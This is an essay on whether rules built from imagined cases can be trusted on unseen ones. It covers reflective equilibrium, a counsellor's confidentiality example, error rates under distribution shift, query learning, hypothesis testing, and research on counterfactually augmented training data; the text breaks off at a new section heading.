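# Whether rules inferred from imagined cases can be trusted on unseen cases

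## How rules are drawn from imagined cases, and what trusting them means

People often form general rules by imagining particular situations. A committee writing a policy on patient records will picture a patient, decide what the staff should do, change a detail, decide again, and look for a rule that fits all its answers. The staff then apply that rule to patients the committee never pictured. Philosophers looking for moral principles work in much the same way, as do law teachers and people who draft codes of conduct. Whether such a rule can be trusted on new cases depends on each stage of this process, so it helps to examine the stages separately.

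An imagined case is a described situation that someone judges even though it has not occurred or they do not face it themselves. A variant is an imagined case with one or a few features changed. A verdict is the judgment on a case, such as "permissible" or "disclose", and a rule is a general statement that gives a verdict for every case with certain features. An unseen case is one that was not used to form the rule. A rule generalises if it gives acceptable verdicts on both unseen cases and the cases used to form it.

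The procedure has five steps:

1. Imagine cases. Someone describes a situation and makes variants of it.
2. Judge them. The same person gives a verdict on each.
3. Fit a rule. They look for a general statement that yields those verdicts, and where the two conflict they change the statement or, sometimes, the verdict.
4. Consult others. Colleagues, experts or members of the public give their own verdicts and criticise the rule.
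5. Apply the rule to a new case.

In practice, people move back and forth between principles and cases. The economist John Quiggin (2010), in *Moral philosophy, casuistry and the ethics of organ donation*, described the middle of the procedure as a loop in which people consider some reasonable principles, compare them with intuitions about specific cases, adjust their judgments on cases where that seems right, and then revise the principles to fit the adjusted judgments. He starts from principles, whereas a drafting committee might start from cases, but on his account neither automatically takes precedence.

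Drawing rules from imagined cases is ordinary practice in ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a philosopher who presents principles and supports them with arguments and examples is probably using some form of reflective equilibrium. Philosophers who study knowledge, causation or responsibility use cases to test definitions, and the standard example is the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and so believes, truly and with good reason, that it is three o'clock. Most philosophers judge that she does not know the time, and they count the case against the definition. Edouard Machery, in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, calls this the method of cases. He separates a case's "superficial content" (here, the make of the clock) from its "target content",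 the part that bears on the question. He also argues that verdicts on such cases are the same sort of judgment that readers make about events in a newspaper or a novel.

Law teachers use imagined cases to test rules in class. A student states the rule of a decided case, and the teacher changes the facts one at a time until the student either changes the rule or accepts a result that earlier looked wrong. In policy debates, people often use imagined cases to persuade as well as to test. One commenter under Quiggin's post remembered classroom hypotheticals about torture and, more than a decade later, politicians and pundits using similar ones to argue for actual policies.

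### A worked example: the counsellor's confidence

A client tells a counsellor something in confidence. A natural starting rule is that the counsellor may disclose it if telling someone would help to prevent serious harm to another person, and must otherwise keep silent. The table compares this rule with one judge's first verdicts on an imagined case and five variants.

| Case | What changes | Judge's first verdict | Starting rule yields |
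|---|---|---|---|
| The client plans to stab his former business partner on Friday and has bought a knife | (original case) | disclose | disclose |
| He plans to scratch the partner's car | severity | keep silent | keep silent |
| He shouts that he could kill the partner, then calms down; he has no plan and no weapon | likelihood | keep silent | disclose |
| He threatens nobody, and asks the counsellor to tell his doctor how much he drinks | consent | disclose | keep silent |
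| His new employer, a stranger to the partner, rings to ask what he says in sessions | who asks | keep silent | keep silent |
| He stabbed the partner six years ago, was never caught, and threatens nobody now | harm is past | disclose | keep silent |

The rule gives a different answer from the judge's in three cases. Two of these differences seem to come from gaps in the rule, which doesn't cover how likely the harm is or whether the client agrees to disclosure. The judge therefore revises it so that a counsellor may disclose if the client agrees, or if telling someone would help prevent serious and likely harm to another person, and otherwise keeps silent.

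That leaves the old stabbing. The judge could add another clause for serious past crimes, or she could reconsider her verdict. Perhaps she notices that she was angry with the client, or that she had half assumed the partner was still in danger, and decides that the counsellor should keep silent after all. The revised rule then fits all six cases. A colleague may well reopen the matter by asking whether "likely" is too strict when the harm is death.

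### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a theory of why this two-way adjustment might justify its results, which Nelson Goodman stated briefly in the 1950s in *The New Riddle of Induction*. He was discussing how anyone can justify the rules people use to reason from observed cases to unobserved ones. He began with deduction, where an argument is valid if it follows valid rules, and the rules are valid if they match the particular arguments people accept. We amend a rule when it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman conceded that this is circular but called the circle virtuous, because the agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification either needs. He thought the same held for induction.

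He compared the work to defining a word. A definition of "tree" has to cover the things that people plainly call trees and leave out the things they plainly do not. Once it passes that test, people can use it to classify objects that usage doesn't settle. Sometimes they even follow the definition against usage, as when a definition of "fish" excludes whales. This is a peculiar account of how a rule reaches unseen cases, because the definition can't be wrong about a case that it alone decides. That is acceptable for borderline shrubs but much less so for the counsellor. If she follows her rule and keeps silent about a danger she never considered, someone may get hurt even if the rule passed its test.

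John Rawls had already proposed a more demanding procedure in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He first asked whose verdicts should count. His "competent judges" have normal intelligence, know the relevant facts, are willing to reconsider, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He did not define them by the principles they hold, because he wanted to treat a match between a principle and their verdicts as evidence for the principle.

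Rawls kept only the "considered" verdicts of these judges. The judge must have inquired into the facts and must feel sure. She must not stand to gain or suffer from her answer. Other competent judges, at other times and places, must have reached the same verdict on similar cases; if a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way, and the rest cannot say, none of those verdicts counts. She also must not have reached her verdict by consciously applying a principle, because verdicts produced by a principle are not a fair test of it.

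The next task is to find what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that reproduces the judges' verdicts. A competent person who deliberately applied these principles to the same cases would reach the same verdict in each one as the judges had reached without them. Rawls also asked that the principles be simple, and remarked that nothing is gained if every case needs its own principle.

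An explication covers only the cases under review, so even a perfect one could fail on the next case. Rawls's paper therefore lists four grounds for accepting its principles. One is the explication itself, if it covers many people's verdicts on a wide variety of cases, so that individual quirks tend to cancel out. Another is that competent judges come to accept the principles after open discussion. A third is that the principles resolve existing disputes and new, difficult cases in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable. Rawls compared this to a scientific theory predicting facts that nobody yet knows.

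The remaining ground for trusting a principle is that, when it conflicts with some considered verdicts, people come to feel that the verdicts were mistaken. In Rawls's example, people often condemn others for character traits they could not have avoided even if they had chosen to, but many withdraw the condemnation when someone points out the rule against it. He thought it desirable, though not essential, to find an explanation of the original error, such as a false belief or a narrow bias. The judge who withdrew her verdict on the old stabbing had such an explanation. Without it, her only reason for discarding the verdict would have been that it conflicted with the principle.

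Rawls returned to the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named its end point reflective equilibrium, the state reached when rules, verdicts and background beliefs have been adjusted until they cohere. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard course, describes the steps of the narrow version. A person starts with their moral judgments, filters out those made in ignorance, distress, self-interest or doubt, proposes principles that account for the rest, revises the principles or the judgments where they conflict, and repeats. Carl Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that the resulting principles extend a person's judgments into areas where that person had no initial confidence, so they are at least meant to generalise.

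The wide version also brings in rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories about other things. John Mikhail points out in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* that the distinction is implicit in Rawls's 1971 book and explicit in a later paper. A counsellor in narrow equilibrium has made her own opinions consistent. To reach wide equilibrium, she would also have to consider the rule "never disclose without consent", the argument that clients stop confiding in counsellors who talk, and what psychologists know about predicting violence, and her opinions might change a lot as a result.

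Norman Daniels, who did much to develop wide reflective equilibrium, worried that principles might match a person's verdicts by accident, as a pattern in a few observations can look like a law of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his remedy was to require that the background theories supporting a principle rest partly on judgments other than those it was built to match. Michael DePaul replied that considering enough cases would weed out accidental matches without this requirement. They disagreed about how to ensure that principles generalise, but a careful person can use both methods.

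Neither version specifies which side should yield in a conflict. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* lists the obvious options (choose arbitrarily, make the change that seems most plausible, or make the change that really is most plausible) and leaves the question open. The method is widely used, but Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, found almost no earlier attempts to state it formally. Two people can therefore start from the same verdicts, follow the method carefully and reach different rules. A rule may also fit the verdicts so closely that it copies their errors, which statisticians call overfitting.

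### Three things that "trust" may mean

Some months later a woman tells the counsellor that her brother, who drives a school bus, has blacked out twice and hidden it from his employer. None of the six imagined cases was like this. The danger comes from the brother rather than the client, and nobody intends harm. Whether the counsellor can trust her rule here depends on what she wants from it.

Someone who relies on a rule may want it to give the same verdict its author would give if she considered the new case directly. This extends Rawls's explication beyond the cases under review. The aim is modest and often useful, for instance when the founder of a clinic wants the staff to decide as she would.

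She may instead want the rule to match what people decide when such a case is in front of them. People's verdicts on described situations may not match their decisions in real ones. For this reason, Rawls excluded judgments on hypothetical cases in his 1951 paper. He required an actual conflict of interests, preferably of a kind likely to arise in ordinary life, so that the judges would know the problem and have had a chance to think about it. To illustrate his own principles, he considered an imaginary example but chose the Inquisition instead. His 1971 conditions dropped this requirement, and philosophers now apply the method to many imaginary cases, such as runaway trolleys and machines that simulate a happy life. Quiggin would partly return to the older rule. To think about what people owe to strangers, he would rather ask about donating blood or organs than about Judith Jarvis Thomson's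 famous violinist, who will die if the person attached to him unhooks herself.

People who face a real case do not necessarily judge it well, though. A counsellor may keep silent only because she expects a lawsuit if she speaks. Rawls would have rejected her judgment too, because he wanted real conflicts judged by people with nothing at stake. A rule that agrees with practice may only agree with what people do out of fear. External validity, the social scientists' term for whether a conclusion holds outside the setting that produced it, is also separate from whether the conclusion was right in the first place.

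Third, she may want the rule to be correct, meaning that it yields "disclose" when the counsellor really ought to disclose. Most people would say this is what they care about, but it is the only one of her aims with no agreed independent check. An engineer can test a rule about loads by seeing whether a bridge stands, and the result doesn't depend on what the engineer thinks. In ethics, the possible checks are further verdicts, or theories that people accept partly because they like the verdicts that follow.

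The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Brandt's objection to reflective equilibrium, along with several replies. Brandt complained that nobody has offered a reason to think that how strongly a person initially believes a moral claim tracks how credible it is. If it does not, the adjusted beliefs may be a coherent fiction. Defenders answer that reflection supplies the credibility, since someone who has weighed the rival principles and arguments is usually better placed than someone who has not. That seems right as a comparison between two people, but it does not show how close the better-placed one is to the truth. Critics also point to a person who starts out certain that random killing is a duty and never wavers. One reply likens him to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, whose findings are unreasonable although he seems to follow scientific procedure.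 But other scientists can show the creationist rocks and fossils, while people who disagree with the believer in random killing can offer him mostly their own conviction that he is wrong.

Screening out bad starting points in advance would require moral criteria, which are themselves in dispute. Two conscientious people may also reach different equilibria. T. M. Scanlon advises tracing where they diverged and asking who made the better decision there, but he allows that sometimes both positions will be equally justified. Some philosophers hold that the method gives evidence of objective moral truth, while Rawls described it in 1974 as "a kind of psychology" that presupposes no such truths.

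Researchers can still measure a good deal. They can put the same case to the same judge twice, some weeks apart, or put it to many judges. They can alter a feature that everyone calls irrelevant and see whether the verdicts change. They can also compare verdicts on a described case with decisions in real ones. Some of these measurements bear on correctness. If ten counsellors consider the bus driver and six say "disclose" while four say "keep silent", at least four of them are wrong, provided the question has a single right answer. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum for the amount of error, but all ten could still be wrong even if they agreed.

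### The error rate of a rule

However trust is understood, a rule does well or badly relative to some mix of cases. A case distribution states how often each kind of case occurs, either in the imagined set or in real life. The error rate of a rule is then:

error rate = sum, over all kinds of case, of (share of cases of that kind) × (1 if the rule's verdict differs from the reference verdict, 0 if it does not)

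The reference verdict is whatever the rule is supposed to match: the judge's own verdict, the decision of people who face the case, or the correct answer. With enough work, anyone can estimate the error rate against either of the first two. An error rate against the correct answer still makes sense to those who think there is one, but nobody can estimate it without assuming some of the disputed verdicts.

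We can measure a rule's error rate on the counsellor's six imagined cases by weighting them equally and using the judge's verdicts as the reference. The starting rule errs on three of the six, or 50%. When the judge withdraws her verdict on the old stabbing, the reference changes, and the same rule errs on two of the six, or 33%. The revised rule errs on none.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every hundred real occasions when a counsellor wonders whether to disclose, sixty involve a client who agrees, fifteen involve angry talk with no plan behind it, five involve a real plan to hurt someone, and twenty are of kinds that nobody imagined, like the bus driver's. Suppose also that the judge's verdicts hold for real cases of the same kind. The starting rule is wrong on the sixty and the fifteen, so its error rate is at least 75%, far worse than on the imagined set. The revised rule is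 right on all eighty familiar cases, so its error rate is between zero and 20%, depending on how many of the twenty unfamiliar ones it gets wrong. Its perfect score on the six imagined cases does not narrow that range.

The formula counts all errors equally, which suits only some purposes. Telling the wrong doctor about a client's drinking is a less serious error than keeping silent about the knife. Multiplying each term by the severity of the error would correct for this, but it would also require judging how bad each outcome is. The five planned attacks in every hundred could then count for more than the sixty clients who agree.

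## Choosing the cases to imagine

A committee writing a rule about confidentiality can imagine a client who plans to stab someone, then imagine the same case with one detail changed. If it relied on real cases, it could wait years for them, because few clients plan a stabbing. Those few also differ from one another in many ways at once, so it would be hard to tell which difference mattered. Computer scientists have worked out how much a learner gains by choosing its own cases, and psychologists have studied which cases people actually choose.

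### Asking about a case of one's own

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considered a learner that tries to identify an unknown rule by questioning someone who can apply it. In a membership query, the learner makes up a case and asks for the verdict. One of her examples is the rule for when one poker hand beats another. The learner might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the answer would be no. A learner without queries has to rely on the hands that are dealt, and might watch many of them without seeing a straight flush beat four of a kind.

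A counsellor who asks herself what she would do if the client only wanted to scratch a car is making a membership query and answering it with her own judgment. The reduction in the number of cases she needs is easiest to see when only one feature varies. Suppose disclosure becomes right once the likelihood of serious harm reaches some threshold between 0 and 100, and she wants to find that threshold to within one point. Suppose also that she correctly judges any case with a stated likelihood.

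She first imagines a likelihood of 50. "Disclose" would mean that the threshold is at 50 or below, and "keep silent" would mean that it is above 50, so either verdict halves the range. She then repeats the question at the middle of the remaining range. After seven questions the range is 100/2⁷ points wide, or about 0.8, and she can set her rule at the top of it. The middle column of the table shows her search when the true threshold is 30.

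| Question | All verdicts right | First verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50: disclose, leaves 0 to 50 | 50: keep silent, leaves 50 to 100 |
| 2 | 25: keep silent, leaves 25 to 50 | 75: disclose, leaves 50 to 75 |
| 3 | 37.5: disclose, leaves 25 to 37.5 | 62.5: disclose, leaves 50 to 62.5 |
| 4 | 31.3: disclose, leaves 25 to 31.3 | 56.3: disclose, leaves 50 to 56.3 |
| 5 | 28.1: keep silent, leaves 28.1 to 31.3 | 53.1: disclose, leaves 50 to 53.1 |
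| 6 | 29.7: keep silent, leaves 29.7 to 31.3 | 51.6: disclose, leaves 50 to 51.6 |
| 7 | 30.5: disclose, leaves 29.7 to 30.5 | 50.8: disclose, leaves 50 to 50.8 |

Suppose she has to take cases as they come, with likelihoods spread evenly over the range, and sets her rule at the lowest likelihood that drew "disclose". The rule will be within a point of the true threshold if at least one case falls in the one-point band just above it. Each case misses that band with probability 0.99, so *n* cases all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. She therefore needs about 300 random cases to be 95% confident of the precision that seven chosen cases guaranteed. To find the threshold to within a tenth of a point, she would need ten chosen cases or nearly 3,000 random ones.

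If random cases come from real life, 299 of them give 95% confidence that the rule errs on no more than 1% of real cases, wherever the real likelihoods cluster. Angluin used a similar standard, due to Leslie Valiant, for learners that see only random cases. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, its rule disagrees with the true one on only a small share of cases, counting each case by how often it occurs. Halving, by contrast, narrows the threshold to a small range but does not show how many real cases lie in it. If the clinic's risk form offers only the values 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the counsellor's rule of 30.5 gives the wrong verdict for every client rated 30, and there may be many of them.

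Halving also depends heavily on each answer. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if the counsellor wrongly says "keep silent" at 50 and then answers the other six cases correctly. She arrives at a threshold of 50.8, so she will keep silent about every danger between 30 and 50.8, although she would disclose most of them if she considered them directly. Later mistakes matter less because less of the range remains. A wrong seventh answer would leave her threshold at most 1.6 points off.

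The later answers don't expose the early mistake, because halving never returns to the half it discarded. One extra question outside the remaining range would help. If she imagined a likelihood of 40 and said "disclose", she would see that this contradicts her silence at 50. With 300 random cases, she would probably notice a single wrong verdict at 50, because about sixty correct verdicts between 30 and 50 would contradict it.

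She could also ask every question several times. If each answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong, independently of the others, she gets all seven right only 48% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 82% and takes 21 questions, still far fewer than 300. But her answers are probably not independent if she remembers what she said before. Halving also soon leads her to close cases, where people's verdicts tend to be least reliable.

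### Finding a surprising case

Most rules depend on more than one feature. Angluin proved how well a learner can do when any one of several combinations of features is enough for a "yes", and adding a feature never turns a "yes" into a "no". For example, a rule might allow disclosure if there is a serious threat and a definite plan, or if the client consents. The learner needs a case that its current rule gets wrong. It removes one feature from that case, asks for a new verdict, and puts the feature back only if the verdict changes. After it has tried every feature, the ones that remain are all needed, and it adds that combination to its rule.

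With ten features and three sufficient combinations, the learner needs at most thirty imagined variants. It also has to ask up to four times whether its rule is right, and three of those times someone has to supply a case the rule gets wrong. A law teacher who analyzes a puzzling decision by changing one fact after another does much the same thing.

Angluin described rules on which a learner that invents its own cases may do no better than exhaustive search unless someone supplies a case that its rule gets wrong. One such rule has twenty features arranged in ten pairs. The verdict is "disclose" whenever both features of any pair are present, and also for one special combination that takes a single feature from each pair. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidates for the special combination. Even a learner that knows everything else about the rule may have to try 1,023 of them, because each "keep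 silent" verdict eliminates only one. With forty features, it may have to try more than a million. Telling the learner that its rule is wrong, without giving an example, does not help.

Angluin designed these rules to be difficult, and few moral or professional rules can be as contrived, but the result still fits ordinary experience. People are good at working out which details of a surprising case matter once they have it, but they have no comparably efficient way to search for such cases. The counsellor could easily have analysed the case of the bus driver with blackouts if she had thought of it. Complaints, old files and colleagues with different experience are valuable largely because they supply such cases.

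Angluin also noticed that although an expert can classify X-rays of possible tumours, a learner may struggle to construct a complete X-ray with exactly the features it needs to ask about. Imagined cases avoid this difficulty because they are incomplete. It is easy to write "a client who is 37.5% likely to attack someone", but real clients don't come with a stated likelihood. A counsellor has to estimate it from what she sees and hears before she can use her threshold.

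### When the imagined mix differs from the real one

People who choose their cases tend to choose hard ones, since an easy case seems to teach nothing. A rule can then look better or worse than it will prove in use, because its error rate depends on how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose that a rule gives the wrong verdict on 10% of routine cases and 2% of hard ones. This could happen if the drafters spent months on threats of violence and an afternoon on letters to doctors. They imagined a set of cases that was 90% hard, while 95% of the cases in the clinic are routine:

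error rate on the imagined set = 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.8%

error rate on real cases = 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 2% = 9.6%

The rule is wrong more than three times as often in the clinic as it was on the imagined cases, only because the mix of cases is different. It is as reliable as before on each kind of case. Statisticians call this change in the mix a distribution shift.

Drafters who know the real mix of cases can reweight the imagined cases to match it. They multiply the errors on each kind of case by a weight, which is that kind's share of real cases divided by its share of imagined ones. A routine case here gets a weight of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and a hard case gets 0.05/0.90, or 1/18. Each imagined routine case therefore stands in for many that the drafters left out. The weighted error rate is 9.6%.

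The reweighted estimate depends heavily on the few cases with large weights. If the drafters imagined a hundred cases, only ten would be routine. A rule that fails on one routine case in ten has about a 35% chance of passing all ten. Its estimated failure rate would then be about 0.1%, but if it failed on two of them, the estimate would be about 19%. Imagining more routine cases is dull but easy, and it makes the estimate more reliable.

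Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of case that nobody imagined, because their share of the imagined cases is zero and there are no errors to reweight. If they make up a fifth of the clinic's real cases, as the unfamiliar cases did in the counsellor's example, the overall error rate could still lie anywhere in a twenty-point range, however carefully the drafters weight the rest.

A clinic can find the real share of cases in which clients consent to disclosure by checking its records, whereas a counsellor who guesses the share from memory may repeat the bias in the cases she remembers. Hard cases are still worth imagining because they show where a threshold lies, and mistakes about them can do the most damage. But a rule's record on hard cases, and even more so on outlandish ones, is a poor guide to how often it will be right in practice.

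### Which cases come to mind

Deliberately choosing hard cases biases the imagined set, but other biases arise earlier, because people choose only from the possibilities they think of. Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman (2019), in *How We Know What Not to Think*, reviewed research on how people pick a few possible actions to consider from the endless number available. They concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely and generally valuable. They thought this habit exists mainly because it helps people make decisions, where considering improbable or bad options usually wastes time.

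In *What Comes to Mind?*, Adam Bear and colleagues (2020) asked people for the first quantity that came to mind for various everyday behaviours and events. The answers combined what people considered average with what they considered ideal. If people think the average is four and the ideal is one, for example, the first number they think of tends to lie in between. In a further experiment, the researchers told people how common and how good different quantities were. How often a quantity came to mind was roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it needed to be both fairly common and fairly good to come up often.

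When how common a case is gets multiplied by how good it seems, cases that are both rare and bad can become much less likely to come to mind. In the counsellor's hundred real occasions, whose figures are invented for illustration, clients who agreed to disclosure outnumbered planned attacks by 12 to 1. If people's sense of what is good favours the clients who agreed by another 4 to 1, also an invented figure, the ratio among the cases that come to mind is 48 to 1. A rule drafted from those cases may therefore work best when everybody behaves well.

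The experiments concern what people think of by default, whereas a committee writing a rule about violence is already trying to imagine bad cases. Asking directly for bad cases probably removes part of the bias, but it seems less likely to remove all of it, because people asked to imagine something going wrong also think of the likely examples first. A stabbing is a fairly obvious example of a danger someone might reveal in confidence, and a brother who conceals his blackouts is a less obvious one. A drafter would find the brother's case more reliably by listing features in advance (who is in danger, from whom, how soon, whether anyone intends it) than by spending another hour imagining cases freely.

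### Testing a rule only where it applies

A tentative rule influences which cases people try next. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Peter Wason (1960) told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. They were to announce the rule when they felt confident. The rule was that the three numbers increase.

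A person who suspects "numbers that go up by two" will naturally try 8, 10, 12 and then perhaps 20, 22, 24. Both fit the true rule, as does every other triple that goes up by two, so the person grows more confident of a rule that is too narrow. Only a triple that the suspected rule excludes, such as 1, 2, 50, can reveal the mistake. Six of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule without announcing a wrong one first. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never reached a conclusion.

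In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987) noted that people mostly test cases in which they expect a "yes", and called this a positive test strategy. Someone who tests 8, 10, 12 may be trying to refute her rule, since a "no" would refute it. Her choice is therefore not clear evidence that people look only for confirmation, though psychologists often cite the task as such. Whether the strategy works depends on how the tentative rule relates to the true one.

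If the tentative rule is too narrow and lies wholly inside the true one, as in Wason's task, positive tests can never expose the error. If it is too broad, only positive tests can. If the two rules partly overlap, each kind of test finds a different kind of error. The counsellor's starting rule, which allowed disclosure whenever it would help to prevent serious harm to another person, partly overlapped with her verdicts. It allowed disclosure about the man who shouted and then calmed down, so a positive test revealed that it was too broad there. It was also too narrow, because it forbade disclosure about the man who wanted his doctor told about his drinking, and only a test where she expected "no" could reveal that.

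Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests are often the efficient choice when what the rule is meant to pick out is rare. Suppose that disclosure without consent is right in five cases out of a hundred, and that the rule picks out five cases, four of them correctly. A case chosen at random from the rule's five has a one in five chance of exposing an error, compared with one in 95 for a case chosen from the rest. A drafter with time for only a few tests is therefore more likely to find an error by testing cases the rule picks out.

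The error among the five is a needless disclosure, but the one among the 95 is a danger that the counsellor will not disclose. A drafter who tests only cases where her rule says "disclose" will never find the second error, however many she tries. If that error could lead to someone's death, she also needs to test cases among the 95, preferably with some idea of what to look for.

### Changing one feature at a time

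A drafter can look for cases outside a tentative rule by varying one feature of a case at a time. If two cases differ only in severity and receive different verdicts, then severity made the difference, at least with the other details as they were. With ten yes-or-no features, changing each one singly takes ten variants, while covering every combination takes 1,024 cases. However, single changes may miss features that matter only together.

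Changing one feature of a case also doesn't test the features held constant. Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem when they tried the method on a large scale. They were training programs to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if a lady is standing beside her two children, who are eating a pizza, it follows that two children near her are eating something, and it is false that they are drinking something. Programs often learned accidental clues, such as the word "not", which people tended to use when they wrote false sentences. Around 2020, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues therefore asked people to make the smallest edit to an example that would change its correct label. They hoped that a program trained on both versions would learn which words made the difference. Researchers call the resulting examples counterfactually augmented data.

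In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained the language model RoBERTa separately on three sets of examples. The first had 1,700 original examples, the second had these plus their edited versions, for a total of 8,300, and the third had 8,300 unedited examples. They tested each trained model on sentences from other kinds of text. Adding the edited versions to the 1,700 originals improved results, but the larger unedited set improved them just as much. On test sentences with an irrelevant negation added, the model trained with edits did worse than the other two.

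Huang and colleagues suspected that reduced variety was partly responsible. An edited example repeats most of the original, and the set with edits contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. Similarly, six variants of one stabbing give a drafter less to think about than six unrelated confidences would. The edits may not have saved any labour either, since earlier work had suggested that writing one takes about as long as writing a new example.

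Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted the edits into types, such as replacing a word, inserting words, changing a quantity or adding a negation. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on edits of every type. For comparison, they also trained it on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the test types.

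| Trained on | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on changed quantities | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved the model on other insertions but made it much worse on negation, where it scored fourteen points below the model that had seen no edits. Training on replaced phrases did less damage, which Joshi and He thought was because this type of edit is broad enough to include many of the others. The harm was common enough to matter, but it was not inevitable. In a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on some single types of edit helped with other types too. For example, training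 on replaced words raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61% to 71%.

Suppose that every pair of examples changes the verb and leaves the number of children alone. The number then appears equally often with both labels, so the program treats it as irrelevant, like the colour of the lady's coat. In Joshi and He's idealised model, where verdicts depend on a weighted sum of features, the program learns to ignore the irrelevant features completely if the edits cover every relevant one. If the edits cover only a small part of what is relevant, the program can make more errors than it would without any edits.

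Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, named this effect myopia and derived a condition for when edits are worth having. Let *e* be the strength of the relevant features that the edits change, *u* the strength of the relevant features they leave alone, and *r* the strength of the irrelevant features that happen to go with a label in ordinary data. (Each strength is the squared length of the weights that the best linear rule gives to those features.) Training on edits then brings the rule closer to the ideal one than ordinary training does if

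*u*/*e* < *r*/(*e* + *u*)

If all three strengths equal 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5, so the edits do harm. If *e* is 3, *u* is 1 and *r* is 4, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 1, so they help. So variants are most useful when they cover most of what matters and the ordinary cases are full of misleading coincidences. The formula assumes a very simple learner, but it accounts for the mixed results.

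People who write the variants can also add coincidences. Many of Kaushik's editors made a sentence false by inserting a negation, which strengthened the accidental clue that the data were supposed to remove. When Joshi and He tested models on sentences that contained a negation but did not contradict the first sentence, accuracy was 63% after training on ordinary examples and 56% after training on edited ones.

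When Joshi and He kept the total at 1,400 examples but spread the edits over more types, accuracy on other kinds of text rose. Later work also suggests that variety helps, though the evidence is less clear. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on between one and four differently edited versions of each example. Its average accuracy on unfamiliar material rose from 58.6% with one version to 64.5% with four, while a model trained on 20,000 ordinary examples reached 61.2%. The set with four versions had only 8,300 examples, but it was two and a half times as large as the set with one, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from variety and how much from quantity. On material like the original examples, the model trained on four versions scored 80%, five points below the one trained on ordinary data, again because the mix of cases had shifted: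 the edits made unusual cases common.

Qiu and colleagues trained their models to compare each example with many others as well as with its own edited version, so that the models would still use features the edits hadn't changed. This mostly did better than plain training on edits. They also tried Fan and colleagues' proposed remedy for myopia, which raised average accuracy on unfamiliar sentence pairs with one language model but lowered it with another. Researchers understand the weakness of one-feature edits better than they did in 2020 but have not found a reliable fix.

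Another approach adds pairs in which the verdict should stay the same. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, worked on programs that score chatbot answers and tend to reward length or tidy formatting. They had a language model rewrite answers to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. They also paired answers with an unrelated question, which made both answers useless, and labelled the pair a tie. With both kinds of pair, one scoring program's accuracy on a standard test rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. Every version that included ties did better than the version that used only the one-respect changes.

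Someone drafting a rule can imagine a variant of a case that changes only a detail she believes is irrelevant, such as the client's accent or how politely he speaks. If her verdict changes, either the detail matters after all or something irrelevant is influencing her verdicts. Drafters rarely imagine such variants because they expect to learn nothing from them.

Irrelevant features are harder to test for when nobody has noticed them, so recent methods search for them directly. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and lists surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task, writing each as a test that a computer can run. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a way to break such patterns. The method finds the two-word phrases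 most closely tied to one label, then uses a language model to rewrite examples so that those phrases also appear with a different label.

A person is less likely than a program to forget that likelihood matters just because it stayed constant in her examples, since she also has other knowledge to draw on. A new member of staff who has only the examples is closer to the program's position. Even an experienced drafter can check her cases for patterns she did not intend. In all six of the counsellor's cases, the client is the same man, and whenever anyone is in danger, the danger comes from him. Her verdicts therefore provide no evidence about dangers from anyone else. Another variant, in which the client fears what his brother will do on Friday, would have provided some.

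## Judging the imagined cases

One wrong verdict at the start of the search for the counsellor's threshold put her rule in the wrong place, so it matters how often people misjudge the cases they imagine. Psychologists have studied whether people give the same verdict when asked again, and whether they judge a real case the same way as an imagined one.

Verdict noise is variation in verdicts on the same case that isn't caused by any relevant feature of the case. For example, a counsellor's verdicts are noisy if she says "disclose" on Monday and "keep silent" on Thursday about the same imagined client. If she always says "disclose" but keeps silent when a real client confesses, that is a different problem, and asking her again about the imagined client won't reveal it.

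### Asking the same person again

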